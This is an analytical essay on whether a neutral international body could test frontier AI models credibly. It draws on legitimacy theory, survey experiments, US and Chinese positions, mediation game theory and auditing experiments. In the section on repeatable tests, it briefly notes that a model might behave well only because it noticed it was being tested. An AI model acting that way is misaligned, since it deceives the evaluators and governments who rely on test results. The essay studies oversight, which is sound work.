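Most research on why people regard an institution as legitimate starts from the work of Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote about the European Union. He distinguished input (whether the people affected take part) from output (whether the institution solves their problems). Later scholars added the quality of the procedure in between. For a testing body, input covers who takes part in choosing the tasks. Procedure covers whether it applies the same rules to every model, explains its decisions and hears appeals. Output covers whether its tests find real dangers and whether anyone fixes them.

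A neutral leader mostly offers good procedure. It may also offer participation, if both American and Chinese institutes accept its invitation, but it has no results to show until it has run a test. UK AISI has a record of finding faults but no Chinese participation.

How much each source of legitimacy counts depends on the audience. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the requirements of legitimacy arise from the interaction between wider social norms and the particular communities that must accept an institution's authority. An AI tester has at least three such communities: the developers, the American government and the Chinese government.

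### A standard for global institutions, applied to a neutral tester

Buchanan and Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies like the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It combines the consent of democratic states, three substantive tests, and requirements about information. They reject the view that an institution is legitimate if states have consented to it. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and weak states often have little choice but to join, so their consent is barely voluntary. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. Buchanan and Keohane also reject global democracy as a requirement, because there is no worldwide political community that could practise it.

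They strongly presume that a legitimate institution needs the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. An American refusal would therefore count heavily against a neutral tester, while a Chinese refusal would not count in the same way. The presumption can be overridden, for example when a democracy fighting an unjust war objects to an institution set up to restrain such wars. By the same reasoning, a democracy's objection would carry less weight if it refused tests only to hide its developers' faults. This standard suits a neutral leader rather badly, because the appeal of a neutral leader is that both rivals accept it. A tester backed by most democracies could meet this part of the standard and still have no standing in Beijing.

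An institution is minimally morally acceptable if it does not persist in violating basic human rights. An AI tester should meet this standard easily. It could fail if it found flaws that exposed users' private messages and repeatedly passed them to a security service that hunted dissidents.

Comparative benefit is a harder standard to meet. The institution must provide something that people can't get otherwise, and its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. UK AISI has more experience than any Swiss laboratory would have for years, so a Swiss tester would have to offer something that only a neutral tester could. The obvious candidate is a test of American and Chinese models under one set of rules that both governments accept. If either government doesn't take part, most of this benefit disappears, because the Swiss tester would then be repeating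 the work of more experienced laboratories.

Institutional integrity means that the body's conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the IMF in the 1990s enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. A tester would fail in the same way if it went easy on a developer because of the developer's home state. Claiming neutrality makes this standard harder to meet, because a self-declared neutral would break a promise by working closely with Washington, whereas Britain, a known ally, does not.

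The last part of the standard exists because outsiders can seldom tell whether an institution meets the other parts. A legitimate institution must produce reliable information, give it in usable form to those who hold it to account, and let outsiders challenge who those people are and what criteria they use. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, in which case the buyer may reasonably assume the worst.

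AI testers have good reasons for secrecy, because a report could reveal a trade secret or teach readers how to misuse a model. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption of openness is strong but rebuttable, so it allows exceptions. They also want outside groups with different interests to check what the institution publishes. The Network's second and third exercises would do poorly by these standards, because the Network withheld which model earned which score. A neutral tester could do better without publishing everything, for example by letting the US and Chinese governments each nominate scientists to read the full logs.

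Openness helps only if the tester understands what it has found. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI and related technologies, from criminal sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. Rost found that legitimacy, which he defines as giving reasons that those affected could reasonably accept, was under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. He suggests this is because overseers increasingly can't evaluate what they oversee. Rost was the only rater and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If he is right, some of a tester's problems with legitimacy will come from the difficulty of evaluating the models, and choosing a different host country won't solve them.

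The standard has two weaknesses as a guide to AI testing. First, it doesn't weight its three tests of substance. They are what the philosopher John Rawls called "counting principles", meaning that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows as it satisfies more of them, and more fully. Without weights, the standard can't settle whether an inexperienced neutral tester is more legitimate than a skilled allied one. Second, the standard is meant for institutions that issue rules and attach consequences to them. A body that only publishes findings claims less authority, so it probably needs less legitimacy.

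### What the survey experiments found

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) used survey experiments to test whether fair procedure makes people accept an institution. Between September and November 2016, YouGov surveyed about 5,700 people online: 1,586 in Germany, 1,393 in the United States, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines. It chose the samples to match each country's population.

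Each respondent went through three rounds, on the UN's handling of military conflict, the UN's handling of climate change, and the IMF. A control group simply stated its confidence in the organisation, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The other groups first read a short favourable description, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. There were six types of description, and chance decided who read which. Any systematic difference in confidence from the control group therefore probably came from the description. These are the average effects over the three rounds:

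| Quality | What the description was about | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic results | Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Technocratic procedure | Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Democratic procedure | Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Fair results | Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Technocratic results | Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
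| Fair procedure | Equal say in decision-making | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so procedure and performance both matter, though neither clearly matters more. The effects look small, but each came from a single sentence about an organisation, and the largest is about as big as the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN on security and in the IMF. The ranking of the six qualities is less certain than the finding that all of them help, because the tests compared each description only with the control group, not with the other descriptions.

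Fair procedure came last, and it had no significant effect in any of the three rounds taken alone. This is weak evidence against a neutral leader, because the experiment didn't really test the impartiality such a leader offers. Dellmuth and colleagues include impartiality in their definition of fair procedure, but the description that respondents read was about every country having an equal say. A tester can give Kenya and the United States equal votes and still be biased, or be impartial without giving anyone a vote.

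The differences between organisations may be more useful. Five of the six qualities raised confidence in the IMF, two (both democratic) raised confidence in the UN on security, and none had a significant effect for the UN on climate. One explanation Dellmuth and colleagues consider is that people expect more of organisations with more authority. The IMF has a great deal of authority and the UN climate convention has very little. If that explanation is correct, a tester that only publishes reports will face few demands, and one that can delay a product launch will face many more. But the public may also have known less about the IMF, so each new fact counted for more.

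The main limitation of these experiments is that they sampled citizens, none of them in China, so they can't show what would persuade a government or a company. Respondents spent about five minutes on the survey and risked nothing, whereas a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model has to consider its lawyers, competitors and launch date, and a government has to consider its intelligence agencies. Public opinion can influence governments through elections, but slowly and alongside many other issues. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) is somewhat more relevant because it reports a survey of 860 members of elites in several countries and sectors, and it notes how little research exists on such people. But that survey was also about existing international organisations. For AI testing, the best evidence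 of what developers and governments will accept is what they have said and done.

### What the developers have proposed

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI developers each described a tester they would accept, and each proposal puts the United States in charge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the most detailed one in July. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reports that he wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers with industry funding and government oversight. AI developers would pay for the new body, and the US government would back it. Most of the board would be independent technical experts, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

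The body would test for dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from agents. At first, developers would volunteer their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the method was shown to work, frontier models would have to pass before being deployed in the American market. The rules would cover all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day, though Elon Musk of xAI only called it a good starting point.

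By the definitions used here, the proposal aims for impartiality but not neutrality. The testing body's independence is doubtful because developers would pay for the tests and the body would answer to the American government. The proposal also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Once testing became compulsory, the body would have some leverage over Chinese companies that wanted American customers, but none over those that sold only elsewhere and little over those that published their weights, since published weights can't be recalled. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access and released his latest model openly.

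Sam Altman of OpenAI had called earlier that month for an international forum led by the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June for a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the legal power to block unsafe models, whereas Hassabis would give the authority to a private body under government supervision. Only Altman's proposal is international from the start, but an American-led forum does not fit what a Swiss or Singaporean minister means by neutral leadership.

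The three men were writing after the American government put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, days after their launch. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide for two weeks while it negotiated without any agreed procedure. A published test before release would make such surprises less likely for developers, but it wouldn't stop the government from acting outside the procedure.

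Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American telecoms regulator, objects that an arrangement among the companies would solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be doing something. He says the international standards bodies for banking and money laundering worked because states that ignored them faced real consequences. TechCentral notes that the plan gives African governments no say in a body that would help decide which models reach African markets. Only the American government would have a say.

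### What Washington will accept

The American government has said more clearly what it will refuse. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump telling other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation." He added that the United States would not allow anything to control or stifle the technology, but he also called for care in managing its "bad elements". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said the same day that he and Xi Jinping both wanted regulations.

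These statements are hard to reconcile unless "regulation" means something different in each. Trump may object to international bodies having authority over American companies, but not to rules he makes himself or negotiates with Xi. The American vote against the UN's scientific panel supports this reading.

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no law enforces it. The inclusion of an auditor shows that the White House will tolerate outsiders checking an American developer. A neutral tester might find room under such terms as a contractor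 invited by the company, but it would find much less as an international authority.

### What Beijing will accept

China's government has long preferred to discuss AI at the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution for AI, and China voted for the scientific panel that the United States opposed. China is a founding power at the UN, where many developing countries vote with it, but it isn't a member of the Network. Xi has also used other forums where the United States is absent. At the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, The Daily Jagran reports. Those offers concern access to AI, so they are little evidence of whose tests China would accept.

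China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of research bodies that includes Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its members presented it to foreign audiences in Paris in February 2025, when its main role was to represent China in international discussions. This makes it the natural body for a neutral leader to invite to a joint exercise, and its scientists could help choose the tasks and review the records. However, there is no public sign that it can make DeepSeek or Zhipu hand over an unreleased model.

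Chinese officials are deeply suspicious of American proposals. When the two governments held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A neutral country could in principle make the same proposal without arousing the same suspicion. Switzerland only hosted the 2024 talks, however, and its neutrality did not save them because the dispute was still between the American and Chinese delegations.

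Since then the two governments have made some progress by dealing directly with each other. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, with the next exchange planned for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly the same, but the Chinese one does not use Trump's term "super intelligence".

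The dialogue may extend to testing. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) gives a similar account of the speech. Exchanging practices is a much smaller step than exchanging models, but neutral countries have offered to host this kind of technical conversation, and the rivals have arranged it without them.

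The November results were limited. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the talks had not taken place and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi urged cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions testing, and it is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month. Bessent also said that an American lead was the best defence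 against "dangerous" Chinese models, days after his government had tightened its restrictions on chips.

The planned US-China AI incident channel may need something like a shared tester. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. They would probably need technical staff for this, perhaps from the existing safety institutes, and a neutral body could help define the threshold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

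### Wide membership against expertise

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives an early account of the drawback of trying to make a tester acceptable by bringing in more countries. It compares three possible groups for writing safety standards and rates each on responsiveness (keeping pace with the technology), legitimacy (broad involvement, protection from capture by industry, and endorsement by the relevant countries) and expertise.

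A group made up of the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly close partners of the United States, rates high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A worldwide group, modelled on the AI committee of the main international standards organisations, rates high on legitimacy but low on the other two. A group built around the United States and China rates medium on responsiveness and legitimacy and high on expertise. The Seoul group would be suited to setting safety thresholds, the US-China group to agreeing on how to respond to incidents, and the worldwide group to sharing methods for studying what goes on inside models.

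Part of this trade-off comes from the definitions. If legitimacy largely means broad participation, a small group must score badly on it, however fair or effective it is. Scharpf's output legitimacy would give the experts some credit for their results. But the trade-off is still real, because the standards organisations typically revise a standard every five years, a period that spans several generations of frontier models. The same comparison reports that some large American companies left the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, amid complaints about weak procedures and politically motivated proposals. Beijing prefers this kind of venue, but American developers have already shown they will leave it.

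Testing may allow a better compromise than standard-setting because the lead's functions can be divided. A large and varied group can agree on which risks to test for and review the report, while a few experienced institutes write the tasks and run the models. A neutral state could chair both groups. This would protect expertise but leave the most influential technical choices to those few institutes, nearly all of which are currently American partners.

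### Do these audiences want impartiality?

Developers and governments may hold back from testing because they fear a biased test, as advocates of neutral leadership assume, or for other reasons. The choice of tester should depend on which reason applies.

Confidentiality is the most serious rival explanation to neutrality, because a wish for one is easily mistaken for a wish for the other. If a Chinese developer preferred a Swiss tester to a British one, it might trust the Swiss to score its model fairly, or only want to keep the model's flaws from American intelligence. In the second case, it would be just as happy with a partisan tester that worked on the developer's own computers and took nothing away. Triolo similarly thinks the incident channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. For an American developer, the same concern favours a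 tester in Washington, or at least in an allied capital, over one in Geneva.

Speed also favours testers from the developer's own country or an ally. Hassabis's 30-day limit fits a developer's launch schedule, and UK AISI took only six days to publish its findings on Mythos. A neutral leader that needed both rival governments to approve its tasks would struggle to match either timescale.

Developers might also accept a joint test because it would replace several national ones, each of which takes staff time and exposes the model again. This would be a good reason to want an international leader, whether or not it was neutral. However, the three developers' proposals, as TechCentral describes them, contain no promise that one test would count everywhere, and no government has offered to give up its own test. The saving is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that it has influenced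 anyone's decision.

Hassabis told the news site Axios that having a model officially count as "frontier" would be a "prestige kind of asset", because it would signal that the developer matters. This prestige comes from being grouped with leading developers, so a new neutral tester would have to attract the leading models before it had any to offer. Prestige also gives developers a reason to take part in testing, but not to accept a bad result.

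Impartiality still matters to each of these audiences in some form. Hassabis wants the same rules for all frontier developers, which suits a company that doesn't want rivals to escape a test it has to take. Chinese officials who expect a trap have an obvious interest in fair rules, but Washington's objection to the UN panel was not about fairness. Whether anyone will go to extra trouble to use a neutral tester is a separate question, as is whether people believe a neutral tester's reports more readily. The clearest evidence that neutrality is worth the trouble would be a developer sending its unreleased model to a neutral country despite having a fast, discreet and respected tester at home, but there is no public case of that so far.

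## Credibility: whether a neutral tester is believed more than a partisan one

Suppose UK AISI reported that a new Chinese model could help a novice make a nerve agent. An official in Beijing could explain the report by supposing either that the model is dangerous or that the British government wanted to embarrass China. If a Swiss laboratory reported this, the second explanation would be much less plausible. This is the main argument that impartiality makes a tester credible, in the sense that its reports change what its audience believes.

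Many diplomats take it for granted that a neutral party is more credible than a partisan one. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina in 1982, wrote that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral". Economists who study "cheap talk", meaning communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, give the idea some support. A speaker who doesn't care what listeners do has no reason to mislead them, which is why people believe strangers who tell them the time.

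A neutral government may care a great deal about avoiding a quarrel, even if it doesn't care which side wins. For example, Switzerland would presumably like its 2027 summit to end in a joint declaration, and a damning report on an American or Chinese model could prevent that.

### A mediator who only wants peace

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, models this weakness as a game. Player 1 holds something and is content to keep it, as Argentina was after it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. Player 2's willingness to fight for it depends on how bad it thinks war would be, which player 1 doesn't know. A mediator has some evidence of whether player 2 would fight, and tells player 1 what it suggests, truthfully or not. Player 1 then proposes a division, and player 2 accepts it or fights.

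Player 1 wants to give up as little as possible without provoking a war. The mediator also loses something if war breaks out, and it may care who gets what. Its bias is zero if it is indifferent between settlements, positive if it favours player 1, and negative if it favours player 2. A bias of 1 means it values player 1's share as much as player 1 does.

The numbers in Kydd's diagrams illustrate the incentives. Player 2 has 40% of the disputed thing under the status quo, and there is initially an even chance that it would rather fight than accept that. The mediator's evidence is right 60% of the time. Suppose the evidence suggests that player 2 will not fight, and player 1 believes what the mediator says. Kydd's formulas imply that if the mediator tells the truth, player 1 offers 50% and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator lies and says that player 2 probably will fight, player 1 offers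 about 58% and the chance of war is only about 3%.

A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore lie. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the mediator's warnings, even the true ones. With these numbers, the mediator is honest only if its bias towards player 1 is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Below that range, it cares too much about peace to admit that a small offer would probably be enough. Above it, the mediator favours player 1 so strongly that it would hide a real threat to stop player 1 from conceding anything.

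Kydd illustrates the result with two real mediations. In 1982, Haig sent an envoy to tell Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military government, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied that the British wouldn't fight. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he had a reason to give this warning even if he thought it false. In 1999, Russian officials warned Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion of Kosovo seriously. He accepted NATO's terms. On Kydd's account, he believed the Russians because they were on his side and would have told him if NATO was bluffing.

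Two cases can't establish much, and NATO had been bombing Serbia for almost three months when Milošević gave in. Kydd himself cites a scholar who doubts both that Russia was still on Milošević's side and that the invasion threat mattered. The model also leaves out most of what mediators do, such as drafting proposals and offering rewards. But its logic is still hard to dispute for a neutral tester whose main aim is to keep Washington and Beijing on good terms.

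### A mediator who vouches for both sides

A closer analogy to AI testing is a mediator who vouches for people. In *The Honest Broker*, a working paper he published in revised form the next year, Kydd (2005) asks when such a mediator can build trust. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains an amount that only it knows, and the other suffers a loss. A player is trustworthy if it would gain no more than 1 by defecting alone, and so has no reason to betray a partner who cooperates. An untrustworthy player always defects.

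The mediator has some evidence about how each player behaved in the past and privately tells each whether the other seems trustworthy. If it wants only cooperation, it will vouch for both players, because this can only make cooperation more likely. If it favours player 1, it can be honest with player 1 about player 2, but it will tell player 2 to trust player 1 whatever the evidence. It will be honest with both only if it would rather neither cooperated than have one exploit the other. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse".

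Bias towards the listener made honesty possible in the 2003 model, but in the later model, which has two listeners, it makes a mediator useless to one of them. The results are compatible because the earlier mediator spoke to only one player and couldn't prefer compromise. The later one can prefer a moderate settlement, which gives it a reason to protect both players from being cheated. Researchers also define "neutral" differently. Robert Rauchhaus, another modeller, found that neutral mediators could be believed, but his neutral mediator preferred an outcome between the two proposals, whereas the neutral mediator of 2003 had no preference.

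An exploitation-averse tester would rather see an AI agreement collapse than certify a model that secretly broke it. Some neutral governments may have this preference, but neutrality doesn't guarantee it. To be believed, a tester also can't be too afraid of conflict. In Kydd's model, a mediator that wants badly enough to avoid conflict will vouch for anybody, even if it prefers a moderate settlement.

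Repeated work can give a mediator a reason to be honest. Kydd considers a mediator who keeps being hired until it vouches for someone who then defects. If it values future jobs enough, it may tell the truth even if it is somewhat biased or only wants cooperation, but not if it is too biased. He suggests that the UN or the Scandinavian countries, which mediate often, could have a reputation for honesty to protect. President Clinton, by contrast, had little reason to think about his next mediation when he brought the Israeli and Palestinian leaders to Camp David in 2000.

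### An example with numbers

Suppose State A has a new model and State B thinks there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. B will restrict the model if it puts the chance above 20%, so without further information, B will restrict it.

First, B hears from a neutral tester who only wants calm and always says "safe", because restrictions would start a quarrel. The tester would say the same about a dangerous model, so B's estimate stays at 30% and B restricts the model anyway.

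Now suppose instead that the tester says "safe" for every safe model and for one in ten dangerous ones. The chance that the model is safe and passes is 70%, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes is 3% (a tenth of 30%), so B should expect to hear "safe" 73% of the time. After hearing "safe", B lets the model in, because the chance that it is dangerous is only 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. If the tester says "dangerous", B can be certain that the model is dangerous.

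A less accurate tester would still be useful, because B would let the model in even if the tester missed up to 58% of dangerous models. B also doesn't need to be sure which tester it is dealing with. If B thought there was an even chance that the tester was the calm-seeking one, a "safe" report would lower its estimate to 19%, which is just low enough for B to let the model in.

These calculations don't use the tester's nationality. An ally of A that always says "safe" is as uninformative as the calm-seeking neutral, and so is an enemy of A that always says "dangerous". An ally of B that wants B to restrict dangerous models and admit safe ones has every reason to tell B the truth. For example, if UK AISI told Washington that a Chinese model didn't need restricting, American officials would have good reason to believe it, because Britain shares many of their worries about China. If a Swiss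 tester said the same, they might wonder whether it was trying to save a summit. But Chinese officials would doubt a British warning about a Chinese model, so an ally of one side can't easily serve both.

A penalty for false reports can solve this problem. Suppose calm is worth 1 unit to the neutral tester and a quarter of false "safe" reports eventually come to light. If its tests show the model is dangerous, lying gains the tester 1 unit and loses it a quarter of the penalty on average. Any penalty above 4 units makes honesty the better choice. The tester's reports are then as informative as those of B's ally, and A has no obvious reason to discount them.

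The penalty can also be too large. Even after a clean test, the model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, so a tester who honestly reports "safe" has about a 1% risk of being punished. A penalty above roughly 97 units would stop the tester from clearing any model. Kydd's repeated game has a similar problem, because the mediator loses its job for vouching for the wrong player but never for a false alarm. A government that wanted useful reports would have to punish false alarms too, at least careless ones.

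### What happened with real mediators

Studies of actual mediation have reached different conclusions about bias, and none of them measures belief directly. Burcu Savun's 2008 study distinguished absolute bias (favouring one side, whatever the relationship with the other) from relative bias (favouring one side more than the other). *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) reports that Savun argued relative bias matters more to mediation's success. By that measure, Singapore's ties to the United States would matter less because it also has substantial ties to China.

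Isak Svensson, a Swedish peace researcher, has produced the most evidence in favour of biased mediators. Using data on civil wars from 1989 to 2003, he found that mediators who favoured the government made a negotiated settlement more likely, but those who favoured the rebels did not. He argues that governments fear rebels will misuse the recognition and power a settlement gives them, and that rebels can reassure the government by accepting a mediator from its side.

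Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, then examined the contents of 124 peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2004. Biased mediators were more likely to produce agreements with power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders, and provisions for justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and so hurry the parties into weaker agreements. This resembles the behaviour of Kydd's calm-seeking mediator, though a weak treaty isn't the same as a false report.

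In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Bernd Beber (2012) reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to mediate it. His evidence for the first claim is qualitative, so it is better at showing that the claim is plausible than at measuring how much bias matters.

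Beber's second claim points to a problem for all of this research, which is that mediators are not assigned to wars at random. Warring parties mostly call for mediation when they can't settle a dispute themselves, as Menninga notes, so mediated conflicts are harder than average. If neutral mediators also tend to get the wars that no interested power wants to mediate, they will have a worse record even if they are just as good. Selection can also make mediators look better than they are. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that mediators from inside the country raise the chance of a settlement but tend to choose the easiest conflicts.

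Svensson classed a mediation as biased if any of the mediators was biased, so some of the successes credited to biased mediation came from teams with neutral members. Svensson also thinks a biased mediator can help in four ways, only one of which is providing believable information. The others are protecting its own side, getting that side to accept a deal, and making up for a side's failure to honour its concessions. An AI tester has little use for most of these, so a biased mediator's success is weak evidence about whether people would believe a biased tester.

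The most useful finding for AI may come from Menninga's study of mediation in civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved several mediators. Teams with a mediator biased towards each side were more likely to get an agreement signed, but only if the team was small. The balance of biases also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way she had expected. By analogy, a joint report by UK AISI and Chinese scientists might convince both governments more easily than a Swiss report, because each government would have someone involved who would have warned it of a trick.

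### A test can be repeated

A mediator who says that a general will fight is describing the general's intentions, which nobody else can inspect. A tester describes what a model did, and others can often give the model the same task again. The tester can also publish the instructions it used and the model's answers, which gives readers evidence to check so that they don't have to rely only on the tester's word.

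A tester also has its own source of information. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay argue that a mediator who only passes on what each side has told it has no effect, because the two sides have the same reasons to bluff to the mediator as to each other. Kydd makes the same point. This argument would apply to a laboratory that only passes on a developer's safety report, but not to one that runs the model itself.

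Bad news about a model is easier to check than good news. If a tester reports that a model gives out instructions for a nerve agent, it can show the conversation in confidence to a chemist from each government. If it reports that the model is safe, it means that it tried hard to make the model misbehave and failed. Readers have to trust that it tried as hard as it could, since effort made a large difference to scores in the Network's pilot exercise. They also have to trust that the model wasn't behaving well only because it had noticed the test. In the example above, B restricts the model unless it hears good news that it can believe, so the tester's reputation matters most for the reports that are hardest to verify.

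Repeating a test also requires access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, a suspicious government can run the test in its own laboratory and hardly needs to trust the tester. Before a closed model is released, only people to whom the developer gives access can repeat a test. A neutral leader could partly address this by having two institutes test every model separately, much as weapons inspectors split a sample between laboratories.

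### The Gujarat auditors

The best experiment on how to make testers honest comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where thousands of factories have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

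Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians returned to repeat a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers made similar return visits to plants under the old system to measure their actual pollution.

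Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the return visits showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every violation that auditors reported was real, about 56% of the plants they passed were breaking the law, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report, much as with the tester who always says "safe".

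Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, which makes it hard to argue that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

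The Gujarat experiment changed the auditors' incentives, not their nationality or sympathies. It introduced random assignment, central payment and return visits together, so it doesn't show which mattered most or that ending direct payment is enough. The experiment also had two advantages that AI testing lacks. Technicians could retest the same chimney, and getting the plant's cooperation wasn't much of an obstacle. The plants also had to fear a regulator that could shut them down.

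### Who pays the AI evaluators

Private evaluators of frontier models work under rules closer to Gujarat's old system than to the new one. Some have developers as customers, such as Irregular, an Israeli security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that dislikes Irregular's findings can hire another evaluator. This isn't evidence that Irregular has ever softened a report, and a security company that missed obvious dangers would soon lose its reputation. But an outside government can't easily tell whether a favorable report is accurate or has been softened to please the developer.

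METR, a Californian non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, has a better arrangement. It relies mainly on donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Developers still decide whether to invite METR to test a model before release, how long it gets, and what it may see. Like UK AISI, METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

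Disclosure matters too, as Epoch AI, an American research institute, learned from its FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and acknowledged that it should have been more open. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, but many people doubted the score, and Epoch could have avoided most of the doubt by naming its funder at the start.

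The right to publish may be as important as money. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that the other reports on its website hadn't required such approval. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and METR was right to tell readers about the review, but a developer with a veto could use it to hide bad results.

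The earlier example shows how much damage such a veto could do. Suppose A's developer privately commissions five separate tests, each of which misses one dangerous model in ten, and publishes only a favourable one. A dangerous model has a 41% chance of passing at least once. If B knows what the developer is doing, a published "safe" result should lower its estimate from 30% to only 15%, compared with 4% for a single test that the developer had to publish. If B doesn't know, it will be far too confident. A public register where developers had to record tests before they knew the results would largely prevent this.

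One proposed remedy is to embed outside assessors in the developer for months at a time. They would see models in training and the safeguards around them, not just a finished product for a few weeks. They would also build the long relationship that gives Kydd's repeated mediator a reason to be honest. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, but the results are not entirely encouraging. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Assessors who worked in the developer's offices and were also paid by the developer would be in a weaker position than those examiners, who were paid by the public.

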